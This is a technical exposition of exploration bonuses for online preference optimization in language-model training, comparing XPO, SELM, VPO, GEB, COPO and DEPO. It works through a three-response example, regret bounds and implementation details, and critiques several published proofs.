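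If C then wins two comparisons, the policy stays where it is. One defeat isn't enough to overturn the guess, but after two the first row has the lowest loss and the policy almost stops producing C. Two labels are weak evidence, though, because a response that is 0.8 better still loses 31% of its comparisons. The bonus grows with every further reference response that isn't C, so after 17 more rounds of A against B the fourth candidate has the lowest loss again and C gets another trial.

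### Why one response comes from the reference policy

XPO draws its second response from the reference policy to test the optimistic guess, not to add variety. In the example, the updated policy gives C a probability of 97%, so pairing its response with one from the reference policy compares C with A or B 96% of the time. If both responses came from the updated policy, 94% of the pairs would compare C with itself, and only 6% of the labels would test the guess.

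At $\beta = 0.05$, the same estimated reward for C would make the policy so sharp that only about one pair in 45,000 would compare C with anything else. An optimistic mistake could then last almost indefinitely. This example shows how exploration can stall at small $\beta$ even when the reference policy has good coverage, as Xie and colleagues warn.

Their proof shows the same thing in general form. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error of the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) - r^*(x,y)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any other distribution $\nu$ over responses,

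$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\log \pi - \log \pi^*\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e]\Big)$$

The first term on the right is negative when the policy is more optimistic than the optimal one, and the bonus keeps it low. The rest is the difference between the reward error on the policy's responses and the error on responses from $\nu$. Labels on pairs with one response from each source measure this difference, while labels on two responses from the policy only measure how the error varies among the policy's responses.

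The sampler $\nu$ does not have to be the reference policy. Xie and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for any fixed sampler and for some that change during training, such as a random choice among all the policies so far. They expect different samplers to have different practical advantages.

### SELM

Zhang and colleagues begin with a more direct version of the idea, in which they add $\alpha$ times the highest estimated reward of any response when fitting the reward. They then replace the highest reward with the average advantage of a policy's responses over those of the reference policy, and subtract the usual KL penalty. Taking the difference from a reference response cancels any shift common to all responses, so it serves the same purpose as VPO's calibration condition. Solving for the best policy gives the same loss as VPO, with the reference policy as the calibration distribution.

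They explain the term through its gradient. The downward push it puts on the log-probabilities can be written as an average over the policy's own responses, in which each response has the weight

$$\alpha\beta\, e^{-\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} = \alpha\beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The weight is largest for responses with a low implicit reward, so training shifts probability towards responses with a high implicit reward. In the DPO gradient, by contrast, the reference policy affects only the size of the step on a given pair.

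Zhang and colleagues also claim that SELM explores more selectively than DPO. DPO training lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses, which they interpret as an indiscriminate preference for unseen text. They offer a theorem to show that the bonus corrects this by lowering the probability of low-reward responses. The argument is weak because the theorem defines low-reward responses as samples from the policy that minimizes the implicit reward subject to a KL penalty, and a line of algebra shows that this policy is the reference policy. The bonus therefore lowers the average log-probability of reference responses, the same effect they treat as a sign of indiscriminate preference in DPO.

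The algorithm they ran differs from the derivation. It divides an existing preference dataset into three portions and uses one per round. For each prompt, the policy writes one new response, and PairRM, a small model that compares responses, ranks it together with the two already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three form the training pair, so some pairs contain no response from the policy. After each round, the trained policy becomes the new reference policy, so the bonus in the second round pushes the policy away from its state after the first round rather than from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues' objection to moving the reference applies here too, since the penalty limits only the change within a round.

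The regret bound in the paper's second version doesn't apply to this procedure. Zhang and colleagues say the algorithm they analyse is closer to XPO, and they credit the proof technique to Xie and colleagues.

### VPO and the reversed sign

VPO's online algorithm draws both responses from the current policy, adds the labelled pair to the data, and refits the policy with the general loss. The calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ can be any distribution that is fixed in advance and independent of the algorithm. The regret bound grows with the largest ratio of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on any response, so the guarantee is weaker when $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ often produces responses that the reference policy rarely does. Cen and colleagues leave a closer study of this choice to future work.

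Xie and colleagues advise against this sampler. VPO does have a guarantee, but it contains a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. This is consistent with the three-response example, in which halving $\beta$ made useful pairs thousands of times rarer.

With a fixed dataset, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offline}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

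With the extra term reversed, the loss favors policies that keep calibration responses probable. The paper shows that the resulting policy maximizes its value under the worst reward that still fits the data reasonably well, which is the pessimism that offline training needs. In the three-response example, with the reference policy as the calibration distribution, the second candidate has the lowest loss, and it leaves the policy at the reference.

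If the calibration responses are the preferred answers in the dataset, VPO's reversed term is an ordinary supervised loss on those answers. The resulting objective is close to DPO-Positive, a variant introduced because DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

| | XPO | SELM | VPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term added to the loss | $\alpha \sum \log \pi$ over the reference responses in the data | $\alpha$ times the average $\log \pi$ of newly generated responses | $\alpha\beta$ times the average $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ |
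| Responses compared | one from the current policy, one from the reference policy | best and worst of one new response and two from a dataset | two from the current policy |
| Reference policy | fixed | replaced after every round | fixed |
| Data for each refit | all comparisons so far | the current portion only | all comparisons so far |
| Setting analysed | responses built token by token; any finite policy class that contains the optimal policy | a variant closer to XPO, with similar assumptions | whole responses; rewards linear in known features |

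The same value of $\alpha$ weights the bonus differently in the three methods. XPO sums both the bonus and the DPO loss over the data, so their relative size stays about the same as labels accumulate. VPO sums the DPO loss but averages the bonus, so the bonus shrinks relative to the loss with every new label unless $\alpha$ is larger for longer runs. VPO's regret bound therefore uses an $\alpha$ roughly proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, while XPO's uses one inversely proportional to that square root.

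### Code and practice

Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to online DPO. In simplified form, the line is

`loss = dpo_loss + alpha * logp_reference_response`

The DPO loss already requires the policy's log-probability of both responses in the pair. In XPO, one of the two is the reference response, so the bonus reuses that response's log-probability.

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after pretraining, includes an implementation of XPO. Its documentation page, *XPO Trainer*, marks the feature as experimental and describes it as a subclass of the online DPO trainer. The user supplies prompts, a policy and a reward model, which acts as the labeller. The trainer logs the reward model's scores separately for the policy's and the reference policy's responses, along with the DPO and bonus parts of the loss. The default bonus weight is $10^{-5}$,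 and users can set a different weight for each epoch. The page's example trains a half-billion-parameter model for about an hour on eight GPUs.

The library pairs policy responses with reference responses, which follows the published algorithm more closely than Xie and colleagues' own experiments did. They drew both responses from the current policy and computed the bonus on those same labelled pairs. They trained for three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, with a bonus weight of $10^{-5}$ in the first round, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was plain DPO. They clipped the log-ratio inside the bonus to between −500 and 500 to stabilize training, a practical counterpart to the bound assumed in the proof. The 2025 conference version of the paper describes its focus as "purely theoretical".

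One of VPO's two experimental set-ups made a similar substitution. Cen and colleagues computed the bonus on labelled responses sampled from a buffer filled during training, rather than from a fixed calibration distribution. So in these runs, as in those of XPO and SELM, the bonus lowered the probability of responses that recent versions of the policy had written. This is still optimism within a single refit, because the derivation works for any distribution that stays fixed while the policy is being fitted. But the baseline changes from one round to the next, and the sampling condition in XPO's analysis no longer holds.

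The bonus in these XPO runs was also very small. At the start of training, when the implicit rewards are zero, a new label pushes the log-probability of each response in the pair with a weight of $\beta/2 = 0.05$. The bonus pushes with a weight of 0.00001, 5,000 times weaker. It could still have had an effect, because small pushes can add up if they point the same way over thousands of pairs. But the three-response example uses a bonus weight 1,000 times larger than these runs did, so it exaggerates how abruptly a real policy would move.

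The analysis also assumes that each refit finds the policy with the lowest loss, which may not happen in practice. For policies that are log-linear in known features, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. But the bonus is concave, so adding it to the loss can create several local minima.

The three-response example shows how this depends on $\beta$. Let the estimated reward of C vary continuously while A and B stay equal. The 20 reference responses in the first batch contribute a downward curvature of at most

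$$\frac{20\,\alpha}{4\beta^2}$$

while each comparison that involves C contributes an upward curvature of at most 1/4. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, cancelling the bonus's curvature at its strongest takes at least 20 labels on C. At $\beta = 0.05$ it takes 80. (If $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, as in XPO's theorem, the number doubles instead of quadrupling.)

The slope of the bonus is also a problem because it is proportional to the current probability of C. At the reference policy, where that probability is 1%, the slope is a hundredth of what it becomes once C dominates. An exact minimizer would go straight to the fourth candidate, but gradient descent starts where the slope is small and may stop long before it gets there. In a real language model, a promising response may start with a probability far below 1%, although shared parameters could raise it as the policy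 learns from other prompts.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge the non-convexity and report that the loss becomes convex when $\beta$ is at least about as large as the range of the rewards. They expect the minimization to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, but leave a proper analysis to future work. Proposition 2.1 motivates deliberate exploration for small $\beta$, so the bonus is hardest to optimize in the setting for which they designed it.

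## When an exploration bonus fails to change what is sampled

XPO, SELM and VPO all start from the idea of favouring reward estimates under which the best achievable value is high. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (published at ICLR 2026), argue that this idea doesn't produce exploration by itself. They prove that under the usual KL penalty, the bonus yields the same policy as plain DPO. They also find that under some other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

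### A condition for optimism

Li and colleagues begin with a condition that any exploration bonus should meet. Let $B$ be the bonus, written as a function of the policy and to be maximized, so that $\partial B/\partial \pi(y \mid x)$ is the push it gives to the probability of a response. The condition is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\right) < 0$$

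where $\pi_s$ is the sampling policy, a combination of all the policies that have produced responses so far. In words, if the current policy gives two responses equally often, the one that training has sampled more rarely must get the stronger upward push. Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ for a language model, so Li and colleagues put the reference policy in its place.

XPO's term meets this condition. Written as a bonus, it is the negative average of $\log \pi$ over responses from the reference policy, and its push on a response is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. If the current policy gives two responses 10% of the time each, and the reference policy gives them 20% and 2% of the time, the pushes are −2 and −0.2. Both pushes are downward, but probabilities must sum to one, so the response that is rarer under the reference policy gains probability relative to the other.

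### Why the bonus cancels under the KL penalty

As in the derivation of DPO, a reward estimate $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)$, where $\pi_r$ is its optimal policy and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The proof has three steps:

1. The likelihood of the comparisons depends only on differences between rewards, so $c$ drops out of it.
2. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the unnormalized probabilities by the same factor, and $Z(x)$ removes it. So the optimal policy doesn't depend on $c$ either.
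3. The best achievable value is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, which is $c(x)$.

With bonus weight $\alpha$, the objective is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$$

and its two parts have no variable in common. The policy that minimizes it is the plain DPO policy, and the bonus only raises $c$. As the previous section noted, $c$ can rise for ever, so strictly there is no minimum. A cap on $c$ would create one, still with the DPO policy.

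The example with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for A, B and C, and $\beta = 0.1$, shows this in numbers:

| Estimated rewards of A, B and C | Resulting probability of C | Best achievable value | The same, with the average reward under the reference policy set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.8 | 97% | 0.343 | 0.335 |
| 0.343, 0.343, 0.343 | 1% | 0.343 | 0 |

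An estimate that makes the policy try C earns the same bonus as one that raises all three rewards and changes nothing.

Li and colleagues' proof is shorter. They substitute the implicit reward, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero. The best achievable value is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over reference responses. That average is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so the bonus is $\beta \log 1 = 0$. They also use this version as a baseline in their experiments, and under the KL penalty its scores are identical to DPO's because the loss is the same.

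### What happens under other penalties

The KL divergence belongs to a larger class of penalties, the *f-divergences*. Each is the average of $f(u)$ over reference responses, where $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The optimal policy then satisfies $r = \beta f'(u) + c$. With $c$ at zero again, the best achievable value becomes

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big]$$

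For the usual KL penalty, $f(u) = u\log u$, the bracket equals $u$ and the average is 1 for every policy. With other penalties, the average depends on the policy. The table gives the bonus without constants and scale factors, for the reference policy and for the policy that answers C 97% of the time.

| Penalty | Quantity averaged over reference responses | Reference policy | Policy that favours C |
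|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0 | −3.35 |
| Hellinger distance | $\sqrt{\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ | 1 | 0.28 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ | 1 | 94 |

The reference policy maximizes the bonus under both forward KL and the Hellinger distance. The forward-KL bonus is XPO's term with the sign reversed, which is the term offline VPO uses for pessimism. Li and colleagues prove the result for a family of divergences indexed by a number $a$, from 0 (forward KL) through 1/2 (Hellinger) to 1 (the usual KL). The bonus pushes on a response in proportion to $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)^{1-a}$. When $a$ is below 1, this push grows with the reference probability, which is the opposite of what the condition requires.

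Li and colleagues then extend the claim to every f-divergence for which $u f''(u)$ is monotone, with Pearson $\chi^2$ as one example. The proof doesn't support this extension, because it shows only that the reference policy is a stationary point of the bonus, which could be a maximum or a minimum. It is a maximum if $u f''(u)$ decreases, but for Pearson $\chi^2$ it increases, so the reference policy gets the lowest bonus. The push is then proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which meets their own condition.

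### Whether the critique applies to the published methods

Li and colleagues concede that XPO, SELM and VPO are effective as implemented, and show that these methods' terms fit their own framework. They credit this to adaptations and approximations that, in their view, the theory doesn't justify. They object that VPO assumes an idealized calibration distribution under which the average reward is zero, then substitutes rejected responses that lack this property.

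The VPO paper doesn't support this. As the previous section explained, Cen and colleagues remove the free constant before they form the bonus, and their condition restricts the rewards, not the calibration distribution. Whatever the distribution, subtracting the average reward under it makes any reward satisfy the condition without changing its optimal policy. The constant $c$ then depends on the policy, so only a change in the policy can raise it. Because the condition also averages over prompts, a reward can still move up on one prompt and down on another, but these shifts cancel in the bonus. In the last column of the three-response table, only the estimate that makes the policy try C earns anything. The cancellation proof therefore applies to a version of VPO without its first assumption.

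Responses rejected during training are not the fixed, independent calibration distribution that VPO's theory requires. That weakens the regret guarantee but doesn't make the bonus cancel.

SELM's derivation also removes the constant, and Xie and colleagues account for it when deriving XPO. Li and colleagues object that both derivations rely on the KL penalty, but this is not a defect as long as the penalty is KL. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the correction into VPO's bonus, which it defines as the best achievable improvement over the calibration policy, so a constant added to every reward cancels.

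The critique still matters for anyone who trains a separate reward model and adds the best achievable value to its objective without fixing the constant. In practice, this could be worse than having no effect, because the gradient of that value with respect to a response's reward is the optimal policy's probability of giving the response. Gradient ascent would thus raise rewards most for the responses the policy already favors, and sharpen the policy further until the loss on the comparison data offsets this effect. Subtracting the average reward under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ changes the gradient to $\pi_r - \pi_{\text{cal}}$, which is positive only for responses that are more likely under the optimal policy than under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$.

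The results for other penalties give reason not to use the unadjusted bonus with them, but they also depend on the choice of constant. Suppose the average reward under the reference policy is zero. The reference policy's penalty is also zero, so the best achievable value can't be negative. If $f$ is strictly convex, the best achievable value is zero only when the reference policy is itself optimal. A bonus calibrated this way is therefore lowest at the reference policy under any such penalty, and it never pulls the policy back toward the reference. It may still fail the condition for some responses. With forward KL, for example, it meets the condition only while $\pi$ is less than twice $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Li and colleagues didn't test this kind of bonus.

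### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues' *general exploratory bonus* (GEB) changes the reward inside the bonus. Under the KL penalty, the best achievable value for any reward $R$ is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[u]$, with $u = e^{R/\beta}$ and the average over reference responses. The implicit reward makes $u$ equal to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which averages to 1 and causes the cancellation. GEB uses some other function of the policy. On any one prompt, the logarithm doesn't affect which policy gets the highest bonus, so Li and colleagues drop it and use

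$$B = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[u(x,y)]$$

The bonus meets the condition if $u$ depends only on $\pi$, stays above 1 and falls as $\pi$ rises. Choosing $u = 2 - \pi$ gives the bonus $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\pi]$, up to a constant, and choosing $u = 1/\pi$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[1/\pi]$. A third variant uses the inverse hyperbolic tangent of $1-\pi$. The term in XPO and SELM corresponds to $u = 1 - \log \pi$.

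The drawback is that $R$ no longer estimates response quality. With $u = 1/\pi$, it equals $-\beta\log\pi$, which is high for responses the policy rarely generates, regardless of the preference labels. GEB therefore relies on the DPO loss alone to keep the policy consistent with the comparisons.

Meeting the condition also guarantees less than it seems to, because the condition only compares responses that the current policy gives equally often. At the start of training, the current policy is the reference policy, so responses with different reference probabilities also have different current probabilities, and the condition does not compare them. The table shows the initial push on each response's logit (its log-probability before normalization) in the three-response example, leaving out $\beta$ and the bonus weight.

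| Bonus, averaged over the reference policy | A (60%) | B (39%) | C (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\pi$ | −0.053 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| $-\log\pi$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1/\pi$ | +0.80 | +0.17 | −0.97 |

The $-\pi$ form moves probability from A to B and C. The $-\log\pi$ form has no effect at first. It pushed C up in the previous section's example only because C was missing from that batch of reference responses. The $1/\pi$ form pushes C down hardest, although C is the response that most needs exploring. Li and colleagues call this form more conservative because its gradient shrinks as $\pi$ grows, but this also means that it pushes common responses down the least.

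A finite batch reduces the problem, because C is absent from 99% of single draws and each of those pushes it slightly upwards. The large downward push comes only when C is drawn. Li and colleagues tested all three GEB variants on a simulated problem with 1,000 possible actions, where the best action had a low initial probability. Training ran for 5,000 iterations with 32 comparisons in each. The DPO policy collapsed onto a worse action, while all three variants found the best one. DPO was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether XPO's term would have done as well.

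The three variants differ so much in scale that one mathematics experiment used bonus weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the ratio of the weighted bonus to the main loss, rather than the weight itself. They found that performance was stable for ratios between about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$.

### Why only rejected responses receive the bonus

During training, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on the response in each pair that the labeller (a reward model) rejected. Every variant lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on, which would work against the DPO loss if applied to preferred responses. The restriction should also help the $1/\pi$ form, because if C is a good response, it will usually be preferred and so avoid the large drop in probability. Restricting the bonus this way improved the win rate in all nine combinations of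 variant and penalty, by 0.07 to 2.58 percentage points. Repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about one point, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

Li and colleagues add that the restriction preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions, but this is unconvincing. Both responses come from the same policy, and the labeller rejects one for its quality, not its rarity. If rejected responses were rare, lowering their probability would discourage exploration. The DPO loss already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so some of the gain may come from penalizing them more heavily.

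### Rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty

GEB treats a response as uncertain if the reference policy rarely gives it. This is reasonable in the first round, when all the samples come from the reference policy, but becomes less so as labels accumulate on responses that policy rarely gives. Suppose the policy has moved to C and the labeller has compared C 200 times. The reference probability of C is still 1%, so the bonus treats C as being as uncertain as it was before the first label.

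Li and colleagues' algorithm can optionally replace the reference policy with the newly trained one after each round, which creates the reverse problem. If a response was labelled many times in early rounds and the policy then stopped producing it, the response looks rare again, so the bonus favours it even though its reward is well known. The sampling policy $\pi_s$ in the original condition would avoid both errors because it covers every round.

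Even $\pi_s$ would measure the frequency of exact texts, whereas a reward estimate generalizes across similar ones. A paraphrase of a thoroughly labelled answer may never have appeared before, yet there is little uncertainty about its reward. Length also distorts the measure. If each token has a probability of one half, adding ten tokens makes a response about a thousand times less likely.

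## Bonuses that track what has already been labelled

How rare a response is under the reference policy doesn't depend on how often the labeller has judged it. To account for past labels, a method has to record the comparisons so far and use them to estimate how uncertain each reward gap still is. Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO, 2025) and Data-dependent Exploration for Preference Optimization (DEPO, 2026) both do this for language models.

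### Confidence radii for comparisons

Suppose once more that the reward is linear in known features, and let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. Let $\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum zz^\top$, summed over past pairs, as in the first section. With high probability, the estimated reward gap of any new pair is wrong by at most

$$b(z) = w\,\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$$

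This bound is the pair's *confidence radius*, and the *confidence width* $w$ is a factor common to every pair's radius. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds the radius to the estimated gap and chooses based on the total. This is the textbook form of optimism, which XPO, SELM and VPO replace with a tilted fit.

This example uses two features, an answer's level of detail and the warmth of its tone, with $\lambda = w = 1$. The two answers in each past pair differ by 1 in one feature and match in the other.

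| Past comparisons | Diagonal of $\Sigma$ | Radius for a pair differing in detail | Radius for a pair differing in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 on detail | 4, 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 99 on detail | 100, 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 99 on detail, 3 on warmth | 100, 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the current estimate puts a warmer answer 0.3 below its rival. After 99 labels on detail alone, the bonus is 1.0, so the optimistic gap is −0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7 and the rule ranks the warmer answer higher. If the estimate is still −0.3 after 99 labels on warmth, the bonus is only 0.1, so the gap is −0.2 and the rule ranks the warmer answer lower.

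The matrix also reflects whether two features have always varied together. If all 99 pairs had differed in both detail and warmth, the labels could not show which feature the labeller rewards. The radius would be 0.10 for another such pair, but 0.71 for a pair that differed only in detail.

The width depends on how one-sided the comparisons might be. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DEPO, proves the bound with a $w$ proportional to $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest reward gap the theory allows. For a largest gap of 1, $1/\kappa$ is about 5, and for a gap of 4 it is about 57. The proof has to allow for every past label being as uninformative as the most predictable one.

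Such radii come from research on *dueling bandits*, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) reviews several of these algorithms. One, CoLSTIM, adds random noise, scaled by the confidence width, to each option's estimated value, then pairs its first choice with the strongest competitor. These algorithms score every option, which is impossible when the options are all possible texts. COPO and DEPO therefore put the bonus in the training loss.

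### From confidence to counts in COPO

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, start from the highest value a policy could have under any reward in the confidence region. For linear rewards, this is the usual KL-penalized objective plus a multiple of

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]\,\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

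They then consider a special case with one separate feature for every prompt and response, and replace this term with a bonus based on $N(x,y)$, the number of times the response occurs in the data. COPO maximizes

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

In the earlier example, the data contained 20 comparisons of A with B and none involving C. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the bonus is 0.22 for A and B and 10 for C. After 200 comparisons that include C, its bonus falls to 0.07.

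Bai and colleagues equate the confidence term with the count bonus, but the two are equal only if a single response to a single prompt has all the probability. With 100 equally likely responses that occur equally often, the count bonus is ten times the confidence term. The bonus is never smaller than the confidence term, so the estimate remains optimistic, but by more than the data justify.

Counting single responses also loses track of what each was compared with. Suppose the labeller compares C with a fourth response, D, a hundred times, and never compares either with A or B. Both C and D then have high counts, but nobody knows whether C is better than A. With separate features, the matrix of differences would capture this uncertainty, because the pair of C and A would still have a large radius.

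The same mismatch affects the regret bound. Bai and colleagues claim that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ in the linear setting. Their proof sums the uncertainty of the policy's average features, but it updates $\Sigma$ with differences between two responses from the policy. It then applies a lemma that requires the average features and the differences to be the same vectors. This step fails for a policy that always gives the same response, because all its differences are zero, so $\Sigma$ never grows and the uncertainty never shrinks.

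### Counting responses that never recur

Two long responses are almost never identical, so nearly all exact counts would be zero or one. COPO therefore estimates counts with a *coin-flip network*, a method developed for games and robot control in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023). Each time an item occurs, the method draws a new vector of random +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict it from the item's features. The flips are unpredictable, so the network's best prediction for a repeated item is the average of the vectors drawn for it. This average gets closer to zero as the number of vectors grows.

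For example, an item that occurs three times might receive these four-coin vectors:

$$(+1,+1,-1,+1),\quad (+1,-1,-1,-1),\quad (-1,+1,-1,+1)$$

The average of these flips is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -1, \tfrac13)$. The mean of the four squared entries is 1/3, the inverse of the count. The result is exact for these flips, but in general it is right only on average. COPO's output layer has 20 units, and with 20 coins the typical error for a large count is about 30% of the inverse count, even if the network fits perfectly.

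Similar inputs produce similar outputs, so a paraphrase shares the count of the answer it resembles. For a linear network fitted by least squares, the expected inverse count of an item with features $s$ is $s^\top\big(\sum s_i s_i^\top\big)^{-1}s$, where the sum is over past items. This is the squared confidence radius without $w$ and $\lambda$, computed on single responses instead of differences.

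The network and the matrix can give different results for unfamiliar items. The radius is largest in directions absent from the data, but Lobel and colleagues note that the network's output tends to be close to zero for an input very different from earlier ones, which would mean a very high count. They correct this by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that a new item starts with a count of about one. Bai and colleagues don't describe such a correction, and without it, the responses least like earlier ones could receive the smallest bonus.

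COPO uses the same three-round procedure as SELM, with a new portion of the dataset in each round. Each time, Bai and colleagues train the coin-flip network on the policy's new answers, then freeze it while they train the policy with DPO and the bonus.

The model generates its answers at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token, so each prompt has only one answer. Each prompt also belongs to only one portion, so the exact count of nearly every answer is one. Any variation in the bonus must therefore come from how the network generalizes.

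This setting could also make the bonus sharpen the policy. When the bonus is averaged over all the policy's possible responses, an equal bonus for every response has no effect, because probabilities sum to one. But Bai and colleagues appear to compute it only on the single stored answer. Any positive bonus then raises the probability of that answer, which was already the policy's first choice. A high count weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

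### Features from hidden states

The features come from a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token before predicting the next one. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested which of these vectors are useful for finding diverse answers. They drew thousands of answers to a question and repeatedly picked the one with the largest $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, where $h$ is the answer's feature vector and $\Sigma$ is built from the answers already picked. They counted how many picks it took to get a correct answer.

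Averaging the last layer's states over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the final token alone. A random projection, which multiplies each vector by a random matrix, reduced the averages to 512 dimensions. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, this selection method was over 50% more efficient than random selection on four mathematics and coding benchmarks.

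Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure as a reward bonus in reinforcement learning, but they reset $\Sigma$ with every batch. An answer could therefore count as novel if it differed from the others in its batch, even if the policy had given it many times before. DEPO combines these features with a record of all past comparisons.

### DEPO step by step

DEPO averages the last-layer states of the frozen starting model, projects them to 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix, and takes $z$ as the difference between the two responses. Its bonus is

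$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y) - \hat r_\pi(x,y') + b(z)\big)\Big]$$

with $y$ from the policy and $y'$ from the sampler. This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the policy's response wins. The logistic function keeps it between 0 and 1, whereas XPO's bonus has no upper limit.

Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the policy and one from the sampler.
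2. Obtain a label and add the pair to the data.
3. Update the inverse matrix: $\;\Sigma^{-1} \leftarrow \Sigma^{-1} - \dfrac{\Sigma^{-1}zz^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{1 + z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$
4. Refit the policy with the DPO loss and the bonus.
5. Every $H$ rounds, replace the sampler with the current policy.

Step 3 needs a few times $512^2$ (262,144) operations, while a fresh inversion would need on the order of $512^3$ (134 million). Keeping the sampler fixed within each block of $H$ rounds stabilizes the responses that the policy has to beat. But in their main experiments, Zhang, Tang and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy.

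They also simplified the bonus in two ways. First, they replaced the theoretical width with one that makes the median radius about 0.02. Second, to avoid generating new responses during each refit, they computed the bonus only on past pairs, as

$$\alpha \sum_{s} \sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_s,y'_s) + b(z_s)\big)$$

The radius doesn't depend on the policy being fitted, so here it can only change the slope of the logistic function. A radius of 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2%, so for a typical pair the record of past comparisons barely affects training. The radius therefore probably explains little of any benchmark gain.

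The two formulas also treat the sampler's response $y'$ in opposite ways. Making it more probable lowers the bonus in $G$ but raises it in the practical version as published. Like COPO's bonus on a stored answer, the term in the practical version raises the probability of responses that a policy has already produced. Neither practical loss scores an untried response, so each can steer the policy towards one only through parameters that different responses share.

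### The regret bound and its diversity condition

Zhang, Tang and colleagues bound *preference regret*, the total shortfall in the chance of beating the sampler's response. The bound has a part of order $\sqrt{T}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ sets the probability of failure. The other part is the cost of exploration. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

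$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{\gamma}} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right) \text{ with diversity,} \qquad e^{O(S)}\, d\sqrt T \text{ without}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $S$ limits the size of the reward gaps. The diversity condition is that in every round, given everything that has happened so far,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[zz^\top\big] \succeq \gamma I$$

This means the average squared difference between the two responses is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. Each comparison then adds information in all directions, so all radii shrink.

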